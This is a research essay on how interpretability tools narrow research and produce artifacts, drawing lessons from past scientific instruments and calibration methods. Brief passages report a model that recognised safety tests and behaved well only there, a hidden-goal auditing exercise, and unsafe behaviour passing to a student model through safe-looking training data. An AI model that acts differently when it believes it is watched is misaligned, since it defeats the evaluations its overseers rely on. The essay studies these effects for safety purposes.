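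TransformerLens 3.0 increased the number of supported models from about 200 to more than 9,000, but most of these are variants of the same designs. The number of architectures only doubled, from roughly two dozen to 48. *The novelty exposed* (2026) counted 171 architectures for next-word prediction in Hugging Face's library on 13 November 2026. Some of the 48 that TransformerLens supports are not on that list, so it covers less than a third of the 171. The missing ones may be mostly designs that few people want to study.

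Feature dictionaries restrict the choice of model further, since a researcher who can load a model may still have no SAEs for it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether the descriptions of latents hold across languages and rewordings. It used Gemma 3 with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, choosing models, SAEs and labels that practitioners use. It could repeat the test on Llama 3.1 8B because that model has its own public SAE collection, Llama Scope. Choosing commonly used tools was sensible for an audit, but it means that even research critical of the tools adds to the concentration on the models they cover.

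Covering every open model would not give researchers a representative sample either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that developers release models to serve particular commercial or research interests. Exceptions include Pythia, a family of models that lets researchers compare training runs and stages of training.

### Changes of direction

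At least two groups have changed direction after getting disappointing answers, which we would not expect if shared tools locked researchers into certain questions.

In Graichen and colleagues' database, the number of probing studies on BERT-type models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing. Growing awareness of the method's limits may explain the fall, but the total number of articles on syntax also peaked in 2022, and researchers were moving from BERT to models that predict the next word. A general loss of interest in syntax would not explain why probing's share of all methods also shrank. If criticism did reduce the use of probing, it took years to do so, since Hewitt and Liang had published their control tasks in 2019.

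*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team largely gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks during 2025 and began to choose problems for their importance to AI safety. Progress on reverse-engineering had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. Newer models also behaved in ways worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested.

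The team's experience with SAEs shows how researchers can become focused on a tool's own measures. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls not learning much in the first half of that year. The team then tried to use SAEs for particular tasks. It had expected classifiers built from a few latents to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were more useful when researchers did not know what to look for. For example, they helped researchers discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person.

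An experiment at Anthropic left the team with a similar impression. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

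Google DeepMind still considers SAEs useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. This supports the view that a popular tool can absorb too much research, and also shows that a team can notice and stop. However, this team trains its own SAEs and has the resources to start again with something else, while a student who depends on freely released SAEs has fewer options. The supply of dictionaries also continued after the team lost enthusiasm, with Gemma Scope 2 released in 2025.

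The new approach could narrow research in a different way. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal. It recommends trying the simplest method first and inventing new ones only when that fails. A study that explains how a model represents something, but doesn't beat a simple baseline on any task, may then look like a failure. The team responds that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. The team also warns that people can focus too much on doing well at the proxy task and lose sight of the real goal.

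It is unclear how many others have followed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists pragmatic work as one of six research orientations but does not count the people in each. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports that 21.8 per cent of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

### AI agents with a fixed set of methods

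AI agents that do interpretability research could make the choice of tools matter more, because one system may run thousands of experiments. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 system in which separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and make revisions. The agent that runs experiments uses a library of 32 methods. Graichen and colleagues counted more than twice as many in research on syntax alone, but they counted many specific techniques separately, while Mechanist's library contains what its developers consider the basic methods.

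For a single user, 32 methods is a wide choice, since few researchers know that many well enough to use them and most tutorials teach only a handful. But the range of methods used across the field could narrow if many groups used the same 32 instead of their own mixtures.

Mechanist has some protection against this. The agent that proposes hypotheses draws on a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and on 43 million papers from 26 fields. Without the database of AI studies, its hypotheses became less diverse as it generated more of them. This comparison shows that the database helps, but not that the system's hypotheses are as varied as those of human researchers. The database also reflects the field's existing concentration on a few models, which agents that learn from it may reproduce.

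The system's results show both tendencies. It tested whether safe-looking training data can pass unsafe behaviour from one model to another when the test includes images as well as text. In one experiment, a student model trained only on safe-looking text from an unsafe teacher gave unsafe answers to 48.6 per cent of questions about laboratory safety, compared with 18.3 per cent for a student of a normal teacher. This work is very different from the usual circuit tasks. But when the system studied how models represent people's beliefs, it ranked attention heads by importance and switched some off, a very familiar kind of experiment. It used Pythia and OLMo because their developers had released versions saved throughout training, which it needed to find out when the heads developed.

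Mechanist's checking agent tests whether a supported conclusion still holds when the method, dataset or model changes. This should expose some artifacts, but it can't introduce new research questions. Researchers could test whether such systems narrow research by giving the same broad topics to many runs of Mechanist and to human teams, then comparing how many different models, methods and hypotheses each group chose.

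Agents may also widen the choice of models by making tools easier to build. Larson plans to have Claude write the first draft of the adapter that TransformerLens needs for each new architecture. If that works well, a missing adapter will rarely be a good reason to avoid a model.

### A study that could show cause

To test whether a tool narrowed research, a study would compare papers from before and after the tool's release. It would also need a comparison group, because topics in AI often grow suddenly for other reasons. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 conference papers. Papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Without a comparison group, almost any tool for language models released in that period would appear to have caused a sharp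 rise in papers.

Qwen Scope, one of the SAE collections listed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is a better case than Gemma Scope for comparing research before and after a tool's release. It came out in 2026 and covers Qwen3-8B, which had been public since April 2025, leaving time for earlier research. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives an exact release date, 31 July 2024, but Gemma 2 was only about a month old then, so there is almost no earlier research on it to compare with.

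For the comparison group, the researchers could use papers that test the same model's behaviour without looking inside it. Their authors have no use for SAEs but respond to the model's general popularity. If A is the model's share of interpretability papers and B its share of behavioural papers, the estimated effect of the release is

(A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

Suppose A rises from 4 to 10 per cent and B from 5 to 8. The estimated effect is then 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points, half of what a before-and-after comparison of A alone would suggest. This estimate is credible only if A and B were moving in parallel before the release. Developers tend to make SAEs for models that researchers already want to study. If they did so here, A would have started to rise before the release.

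The release of TransformerLens 3.0 in April 2026 allows a different comparison. It added many models that users had requested, but a handful of frequently requested ones still had no adapter. Researchers wanted to study both groups, so a larger rise in papers on the newly supported models would suggest that support caused the difference. Papers that use NNsight provide a further check, because NNsight could already run these models. If its users also began studying them at the same time, the new version of TransformerLens was probably not the reason. Papers take months to write, so this study would need data from 2027.

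The researchers should also measure how evenly work is spread. If p_m is the share of papers on model m, the effective number of models is

N = 1 / Σ p_m²

If ten models have equal shares of the papers, N is 10. If one model has 58 per cent of the papers and 42 others have 1 per cent each, N is about 2.9, even though the papers cover 43 models. A tool could therefore increase the number of models in use while leaving most work on one of them.

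The questions that papers study are harder to count than the models they use. For each paper, coders would have to record what it tries to explain, such as one predicted word or a long conversation, and whether the explanation consists of heads, latents or something else. Language models can now do much of this coding. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) used one to select relevant papers from 14,676 search results and classify their methods. *The novelty exposed* had two models from different companies code each document separately, with an exact quotation for every answer. A third model settled disagreements. No person had yet checked that coding, so a new study should have people recode a random sample.

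A research question can make up a smaller share of papers without losing researchers. If SAE papers grew from 50 to 300 a year and other interpretability papers from 150 to 200, the others' share would fall from 75 to 40 per cent even though their number had grown. To look for losses, the study could follow people who had published on other methods before the release. It would be good evidence of narrowing if they switched to the new tool more often than similar researchers working on models the tool did not cover, and nobody took up the questions they left.

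## Findings that earlier scientific instruments produced by themselves

Researchers in other sciences have also mistaken products of their instruments or software for discoveries. Repeating the experiment with the same equipment seldom exposed the mistake. Somebody usually had to prepare the sample differently, analyse a blank sample, or go back to the raw data. Scientists have also made the opposite mistake, and for decades dismissed a real part of the cell as an artifact.

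### Mesosomes

In the 1950s, electron microscopists began to see folded membranes inside bacteria, later called mesosomes. To see inside a cell, they had to fix it chemically, usually with osmium tetroxide, embed it in resin and cut it into very thin slices. An improved preparation method from 1958 made the images reproducible. Mesosomes also suited the theories of the time. Some biologists took them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in larger cells. Others thought mesosomes attached the DNA to the cell membrane and separated the two copies when the cell divided.

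Around 1967, Nanne Nanninga at the University of Amsterdam tried freeze-fracturing, which needs no chemical fixation. The microscopist freezes living cells, breaks them open in a vacuum and makes a metal cast of the broken surface. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls the outcome, which is easiest to see next to the standard method:

| Fixed with osmium first? | Method of viewing | Mesosomes |
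|---|---|---|
| Yes | Thin slices | Visible |
| No | Freeze-fracturing | Not visible |
| Yes | Freeze-fracturing | Visible |

The last row shows that freeze-fracturing can reveal mesosomes, which made the fixative the obvious explanation for them. Conference audiences nevertheless reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Nanninga ended a 1971 paper by remarking only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions from fixed cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012), microbiologists did not generally accept that mesosomes were artifacts until the mid-1980s, after other experiments had shown that the fixatives damage membranes.

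Philosophers still disagree about what changed microscopists' minds about mesosomes. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that microscopists had not relied on agreement between independent methods, and would not have been justified in doing so. In *Defending Robustness* (1994), Sylvia Culp replied that they had, and that the more robust evidence eventually counted against mesosomes. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, argued instead that microscopists judged images by whether the process that produced them was reliable. Hudson's account fits Nanninga's experiment better. For years some methods showed mesosomes and others did not, and nobody has a way to measure which side of such a split is more robust. Nanninga's comparison with and without osmium avoided this problem by identifying a cause.

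The closest parallel in interpretability is an intervention that puts a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Osmium rearranged membranes into a structure that living cells lacked, and the misleading patch in Makelov and colleagues' small network similarly switched on a hidden value that is otherwise always zero.

*Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* later reported that mesosome-like structures were frequent in bacteria treated with a growth-inhibiting substance and inconspicuous in untreated ones. An artifact can therefore contain information about the sample, in this case probably about damage to its membranes. *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (Afonso, Botting and colleagues, January 2026) described similar folds in about 35 per cent of the cells examined, which were frozen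 rapidly without chemical fixation. The conclusion that mesosomes are artifacts was therefore too broad, since the evidence for it concerned particular species and a particular preparation. The 2026 finding doesn't show that the mesosomes of the 1960s were real, though, because microscopists had mainly reported those in a different group of bacteria.

### Brain activity in a dead fish and in people at rest

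Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels for a response at a significance threshold of 0.001, without correcting for multiple comparisons. About eight voxels should pass by chance. Sixteen passed, and some of them formed a cluster in the salmon's brain, but none passed when the researchers applied a correction.

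The salmon was a demonstration, and few people doubted that corrections matter in principle. Yet about 40 per cent of fMRI papers in one sample reported no corrections. Papers that did correct had a more surprising problem.

Many of these papers tested clusters of voxels. The software first keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then checks whether any group of neighbouring survivors is larger than noise would produce. The size that noise would produce depends on how strongly noise in one voxel resembles noise in its neighbours. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the three most common software packages on brain scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if these people had performed a task, drew random groups of 20 or 40, and counted how often the software found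 a significant effect in nearly two million analyses. The rate should have been 5 per cent, but it reached 60 per cent with a preliminary threshold of 0.01.

The packages relied on two false assumptions. The first was that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it persists over longer distances, so large clusters arise by chance more often. The second was that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain. While testing, Eklund and colleagues also found a bug in one package that had made clusters look too significant for 15 years.

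The damage depended heavily on default settings. A threshold of 0.001 gave much lower error rates than 0.01. About 70 per cent of studies using one package kept its default of 0.001, while about 65 per cent of those using another kept its default of 0.01. Most researchers apparently accepted the default, so their choice of package determined whether they ran a fairly safe analysis or a bad one. Users of circuit-finding software are in the same position when they accept its standard threshold or ablation method.

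Eklund and colleagues compared the packages against a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the two groups many times and records the size of the largest cluster each time. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, and it worked for every comparison of two groups. When they reanalysed real experiments, one cluster's p-value rose from 0.018 to 0.249.

However, even the permutation test sometimes gave too many false positives for single groups. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) traced this partly to large veins. Signals from the same veins appeared in many people's scans and happened to match the invented task. Heap and colleagues' random language models have the same problem, because they retain information about individual words. In both cases, a positive result on the null data may reflect a real signal, though not the one researchers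 want to find.

The 2016 journal version of the fMRI study then caused a misunderstanding of its own. It stated that the results called into question some 40,000 studies, and newspapers reported that fMRI in general was suspect. Thomas Nichols, one of the three researchers, publicly regretted the number, which was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) gives Nichols's rougher but more relevant calculation. It multiplies the 40,000 by the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that tested clusters, and the share of those with a threshold of 0.01 or looser:

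40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

About 13,000 other papers had made no correction for multiple comparisons. The journal at first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues lowered the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers.

Even those 2,500 papers aren't all wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis. The worst rate in the journal version was roughly a 70 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) points out that this does not mean 70 per cent of positives are false. If 100 studies each report six real clusters, and 70 of them also report a false one, then 70 of 670 clusters are false, or about 10 per cent.

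### Protein structures with the wrong hand

In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that transports fatty molecules across bacterial membranes, and later published structures of related proteins. The group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystal and calculate the positions of its atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Part of the calculation relies on small differences between pairs of measurements. A program inherited from another laboratory swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference. The resulting map was a mirror image of the correct one, and the group fitted its model of the protein to it.

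A mirror image of a protein still looks much like a protein, and the maps were too blurred to make the error obvious. The group's later structures did not expose it either, because the same program had processed their data. In 2006, two researchers in Zurich published the structure of a similar protein that was plainly incompatible with Chang's. Chang's group went back to its data, found the swapped columns and retracted five papers, the first of which had been published five years earlier.

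Jacopin's misplaced hook closely resembles Chang's case, because correct transcoder code received the wrong activation. The sign error that a script can make in direct logit attribution by leaving out LayerNorm's weights is also similar. Chang's case suggests that such errors are most dangerous when the wrong result looks as orderly as the right one, since a program that scrambled the data at random would not have produced a map worth publishing.

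### Einstein from noise

Cryo-electron microscopy determines a molecule's structure from many very noisy images of frozen copies. Before averaging the images, the software must align them, and may do so by comparing each one with a template, a picture of what the researcher expects. In 2009, Shatsky and colleagues used a photograph of Albert Einstein as the template for 1,000 images of pure noise. The average, which *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reproduces, shows Einstein's face.

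The reason is easier to see with a simpler template, such as a single bright dot on a black square of 100 by 100 pixels. To line up a noise image with this template, the software slides the image until its brightest pixel lies where the dot is. The brightest of 10,000 random pixels is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. When the software averages 1,000 of these aligned images, the pixel at the dot's position stays at about 3.9 while the others average out to within about 0.03 of zero, which produces a sharp dot that none of the images contained.

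For any template x, the software chooses a shift Rᵢ for each noise image nᵢ and then averages the shifted images:

Rᵢ = the shift ℓ that maximises ⟨nᵢ, T_ℓ x⟩

x̂ = (1/M) Σᵢ T_{−Rᵢ} nᵢ

Here T_ℓ shifts an image by ℓ, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding the results. For any fixed shift, this sum is zero on average. But the software keeps the largest of thousands of sums, which is nearly always positive, so each image contributes a faint trace of the template.

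Any image is a sum of waves, and the positions of their crests largely determine its edges and outlines. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) proves that as the number of noise images M grows, the crest positions in the average of the aligned images converge on those of the template, with a squared error proportional to 1/M. More data therefore makes this artifact clearer. The strengths of the waves need not match, so the face is recognisable but not identical to the photograph. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) shows that in a related alignment problem, a weak real signal may barely affect the average. Under certain conditions, a signal of strength η changes the average by an amount on the order of η², so halving a faint signal cuts its effect to about a quarter.

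Specialists had known of the effect for years before it became the subject of a public dispute in 2013. A team had published the structure of an HIV molecule, and critics, including Richard Henderson, questioned whether the team's images contained the molecule at all. The journal printed four follow-up papers. The Einstein experiment could not settle the question, but it showed that a convincing average did not prove the molecule was in the images.

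SAE training has a partly similar loop. A latent is active on the activations that match its encoder weights, and training then moves its decoder direction towards those activations. K-means clustering repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. Balanov and colleagues mention a related result, that one round of k-means on pure noise leaves the centres positively correlated with their starting positions.

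For example, suppose that points form a round, two-dimensional cloud with no clusters, and k-means starts with one centre to the north and one to the south. It assigns the northern half of the cloud to one centre and the southern half to the other. The centres settle about 0.8 standard deviations north and south of the middle, and with enough points, further rounds barely move them. If the centres had started in the east and west, k-means would have produced an eastern and a western cluster that were just as stable.

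Real activations are not spread equally in all directions, so they pull an SAE's directions away from their starting positions. Korznikov and colleagues used frozen dictionaries to study how far. The comparison with Einstein is also incomplete, because an SAE starts from random directions and not from a picture of what the researcher hopes to see, so its starting point can't favour a latent for deception over one for punctuation.

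A researcher's expectations are more likely to affect the result when somebody chooses the examples. *Structure from Noise* (2025) describes a second bias in cryo-electron microscopy. If the software searches pure noise for the patches that best match a template, the average of those patches resembles the template, even without alignment. A researcher who reads only the passages that activate a latent most strongly is making the same kind of selection.

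### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Observers detected it mainly by looking for a slight brightening of a faint spark or a glowing screen, which they had to judge by eye in a dark room. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect, while many elsewhere tried and failed. Blondlot also reported that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and he measured the positions of its lines to a fraction of a millimetre.

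The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and quietly removed the prism while the room was dark. The observer kept reporting lines in the same positions, which would have been impossible if the prism was producing them. Wood published an account in *Nature* that autumn, and interest in N-rays soon collapsed outside France, about a year and a half after the first announcement.

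The detector here was a person who knew what the result should be. Someone who reads passages to confirm that a latent means "legal language" is in a similar position, and so is a language model given the strongest examples and asked to find the pattern. A colleague could easily adapt Wood's test by secretly replacing the latent's passages with those of another latent, or of a random direction, and checking whether the reader still finds legal language. Bolukbasi and colleagues' blind reading of BERT's top sentences was a similar test.

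Replicating the N-ray experiment did not protect against error, because the people who succeeded used the same method of judging the result. Blondlot's supporters could also easily dismiss a failed replication by saying that the critics' eyes were not sensitive enough, which nobody could check from a published report.

### The Golgi apparatus

The Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi stained nerve cells with silver in 1898 and saw a dark network inside them. Biologists argued for the next half century about whether it was real. The stain was unreliable, the network's appearance varied with the recipe, and it was hard to see anything similar in living cells. Many concluded that the chemicals had created it.

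In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude, two leading cell biologists, tested the suspicion that the Golgi apparatus was an artifact. They showed that fatty material could form similar-looking figures during preparation, and concluded that the suspicion was right. Within a few years, electron microscopists found a stack of flattened membranes in the same part of the cell without using silver. Biochemists later isolated these membranes and identified enzymes in them. Palade's own laboratory traced newly made proteins through the Golgi apparatus on their way out of the cell.

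Palade and Claude had shown that preparation could produce such a figure, but not that it had produced the Golgi apparatus. To show that, they would have needed something like Nanninga's comparison, in which the structure was present with the suspected cause and absent without it. Similarly, Heap and colleagues' finding that latents from random networks can get good descriptions doesn't show that a trained model's latents are artifacts.

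The early electron microscopists who confirmed the Golgi apparatus fixed their cells with osmium, which later produced the mesosome artifact. Because osmium preserved one structure and created another, biologists could not settle whether a structure was real by deciding whether osmium was reliable in general. The same is probably true of SAEs. Showing that one latent is valid or spurious does not establish whether the other 16,000 in the dictionary are valid.

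### What settled the disputes

The false results that scientists believed were usually easy to repeat. Microscopists saw mesosomes in many laboratories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses them as an example of perfectly replicable data that turned out to be unreliable. The fMRI packages would have given the same inaccurate p-value each time a user reran an analysis.

The successful tests changed a specific part of the experiment. Nanninga left out the fixative, Wood removed the prism, and Eklund and colleagues removed the task. The tool is the likely source of a finding that persists without its supposed cause, or that disappears without a chemical that should only preserve it. The crystallographers in Zurich are a partial exception. Their structure conflicted with the one from Chang's group but did not show why, and Chang's group found the cause only by going back to its own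 data.

A null sample also has to be realistic. Before public collections of brain scans existed, researchers mostly checked fMRI statistics on simulated data, which can easily share the software's assumptions. One package calculated its cluster thresholds by smoothing random noise with a bell-shaped filter, so testing them on similar noise would not have revealed a problem. The equivalent for SAEs would be testing only on artificial activations made by adding up sparse directions, because the method assumes that real activations have this structure.

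Scientists did not always accept the evidence quickly. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, Eklund and colleagues had published quite similar results years before the 2016 paper without attracting much attention. Nanninga's experiments preceded the general rejection of mesosomes by more than a decade. Belief in N-rays collapsed much faster, perhaps because Wood's test needed no statistics or unfamiliar technique, and anyone could understand it from a short letter.

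These are famous cases, however, not a random sample, and they can't include artifacts that no one exposed. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often instruments mislead people or to conclude that artifacts always come to light.

### Where a neural network differs

Interpretability researchers can make comparisons that these scientists could not, so they have much less excuse for leaving them out. A microscopist can't fix a bacterium and also see how the same living cell would have looked without fixation, but a researcher with a model's weights can record every activation, intervene, and compare the two runs number by number. Eklund and colleagues relied on scans of hundreds of volunteers that other scientists were willing to share, whereas anyone can randomise the weights of GPT-2 small in seconds and repeat an analysis on the same text. Researchers can even build a network with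 a known mechanism, while no biologist in 1960 could build a bacterium that certainly had mesosomes.

Randomising a network's weights is a cruder control than Wood's removal of the prism. Wood removed one part and left everything else in place, but randomising the weights destroys everything the model has learned. If a circuit for name repetition looks better in the trained model than in a random one, training made some difference, but the circuit could still be the wrong explanation. Removing only the ability in question, for example by training a second model on text without repeated names, would be closer to Wood's test but far more expensive.

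Biologists could separate the Golgi apparatus from the rest of the cell and measure what its enzymes did, while nobody ever managed to isolate a mesosome. Interpretability researchers have a harder time getting this kind of independent evidence, because most rival methods for finding latents read the same activations. They have to get it from the model's behaviour, for example by testing predictions about how the model will answer prompts that weren't used to find the latent.

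## How instruments are calibrated, and how interpretability tools could be

Calibrating an instrument means measuring something whose value is known and recording the error. If a kitchen scale always shows 1,030 grams for a one-kilogram weight, its owner can divide every reading by 1.03. If the readings scatter between 950 and 1,050 grams, no correction will help, but the owner knows how far off a reading might be. Neither result applies to a ten-kilogram sack, because the test didn't cover that weight.

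The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* lists calibration among the ways to check a result when there is no other type of apparatus to compare it with. Running an analysis on a network with random weights is a limited form of calibration, because it covers only cases where the analysis should find nothing. Researchers also need cases where it should find something they already know is there.

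### Test objects in MRI scanners

An MRI scanner can measure T1, which describes how quickly tissue regains its magnetisation after a radio pulse. Doctors might use it to tell aggressive brain tumours from slower ones, but only if different scanners give the same number. Keenan, Gimbutas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-site, multi-platform comparison of MRI T1 measurement using the system phantom*, tested 27 scanners with phantoms, which are test objects of known content. Each phantom held 14 small spheres of nickel chloride solution. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had measured their T1 to within 1.5 per cent by a more accurate method. The team shipped two phantoms from site to site and expressed each error as

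(measured T1 − known T1) / known T1

A slow scanning method measured T1 with fairly small errors. With a faster, widely available method, the stronger scanners from one manufacturer read about 15 per cent too low, and those from two others read about 7 per cent too high. A typical T1 is 1,863 milliseconds for a glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour, and 1,355 for a low-grade glioma. A scanner that reads 15 per cent low would show about 1,584 for the glioblastoma, which is closer to the low-grade figure.

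A phantom shows the size of an error but not its cause. Keenan and colleagues suspected an uneven radio field, partly because the error depended on a sphere's position, but they had no maps of the field. Phantoms also can't show how a measurement responds to processes in living tissue. Repeated phantom scans are a good way to detect drift. For *Adult brain T1 and T2 values measured at 3 T* (2025), Jordanova, Ogier and colleagues scanned a phantom in the same sessions as their volunteers, 11 times over 99 days.

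### Known RNA in gene sequencing

Biologists estimate how active a gene is by counting the RNA copies that cells make from it. To check the counts, they can add known amounts of artificial RNA, called spike-ins, to the sample. *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling* describes a standard set of 92 RNAs that comes in two mixtures. A laboratory that sequences both should find one group of RNAs four times as common in the first mixture as in the second, another half as common, another two thirds as common, and the last equally common.

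*Single-cell RNA-Seq resolves cellular complexity in sensory organs*, a study of the newborn inner ear, used spike-ins to find out how little RNA could be detected. The spike-ins showed up in only one of four runs at a dilution of 1 to 40,000, and in all five runs at 1 to 20,000. In one of those five, they seemed to have degraded, probably because someone had diluted them too early. Without the other four runs, the researchers might have blamed the sequencing for a problem with the spike-ins.

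*Nanopore direct RNA sequencing and the epitranscriptome* notes that laboratories usually add spike-ins after isolating the RNA, so the spike-ins can't be used to detect losses during isolation. The standard set of spike-ins also covers a limited range of lengths and chemical compositions, according to *Biological controls for standardization and interpretation of adaptive immune receptor repertoire profiling*, and natural RNAs outside that range may behave differently.

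Spike-ins can help locate an error as well as detect it. *Rational probe design for efficient rRNA depletion and improved metatranscriptomic analysis* added them to some samples before a step that removes unwanted RNA and to others after it. Any difference between the two sets of samples would point to that step. Interpretability researchers could similarly add a known direction to a model's activations before an SAE processes them and, in a second test, give the labelling model passages chosen to illustrate a known concept. If the label is right only in the second test, the SAE probably lost the signal.

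### Secret signals at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves from tiny changes in the distances between mirrors several kilometres apart. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how its operators imitate a wave by moving the mirrors. This tests everything from the detector to the analysis software. *Spotlight searches for continuous gravitational waves triggered on radiometer candidates* (2026) reports a search for waves from spinning neutron stars that recovered four of five such imitation signals. The fifth imitated a star whose rotation slows much faster than the search allowed for, so the search would have missed a real star of that kind too.

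LIGO's operators have injected thousands of test signals at recorded times. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) reports that they kept a few secret from the analysts until the searches were complete. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an early exercise in which the number of secret signals was "possibly zero". Because there might have been no secret signal to find, the analysts couldn't keep lowering their standards until they found one.

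In the best-known exercise, a few team members secretly planted a signal that LIGO and its European partner Virgo picked up in September 2010. It looked like the merger of two very dense objects and seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so members called it the Big Dog. Their colleagues spent about six months checking the signal and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before they learned in March 2011 that it had been planted.

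Secret injections test analysts' judgement as well as their equipment, including whether the analysts are too cautious to accept a real signal. But injections can't test whether analysts would recognise a signal that nobody has thought of simulating. If the theory that predicts the shape of the waves were wrong, the injections and the search would contain the same error.

### Three laboratories and one cloth

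Several laboratories can also measure the same sample without knowing what result to expect. In 1988, laboratories in Arizona, Oxford and Zurich used radiocarbon to date the Shroud of Turin, which many people believed to be the burial cloth of Jesus. Each received a piece of the shroud and samples of three other textiles in coded containers. The results for the other textiles fitted their independently known ages, and the combined date for the shroud was between 1260 and 1390.

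The blinding was imperfect because the shroud has a distinctive weave. Even so, comparing the results showed that the three dates for the shroud differed by slightly more than their stated errors would explain, which no laboratory could have learned alone. However, all the pieces of the shroud came from one corner. If that corner was unrepresentative, for example because of a later repair, the laboratories would all have been wrong in the same way.

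### When nobody knows the right answer

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that calibration can't settle a dispute about something nobody has reliably detected before. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, but others who built similar detectors found nothing. Physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect before they could decide who had a good detector, but they needed a good detector to find out. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. In Perovic's summary of the argument (*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, 2017), only an agreement that is essentially external to the experiments can break it.

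The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can calibrate with a surrogate signal, which stands in for the real one. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and found that their data-processing method detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might look different from the pulses. The critics then applied Weber's method to their own data and still found no gravitational waves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin calls this dispute untypical of physics experiments, since a surrogate is usually less controversial. The regress also doesn't arise when success is obvious. Collins acknowledged that nobody trying to copy a new type of laser ever doubted whether one was working.

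In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists improved thermometers when they had no independent measure of temperature to check them against. They began with the human sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that liquid in a tube rises as it warms. The tube then proved more consistent than the sense and could correct it. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, and Regnault preferred them.

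This kind of test can disqualify an instrument but can't prove it correct, because instruments of one type may share an error. SAEs do badly on a similar test. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs differing only in their random seed shared fewer than half of their latents.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Interpretability researchers can make their own phantoms by compiling programs into transformers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler that produced the small transformers on which Miller and colleagues tested circuit searches. It compiles programs written in a language with two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, and the compiler turns it into an MLP. The other selects positions and averages their values, and the compiler turns it into an attention head.

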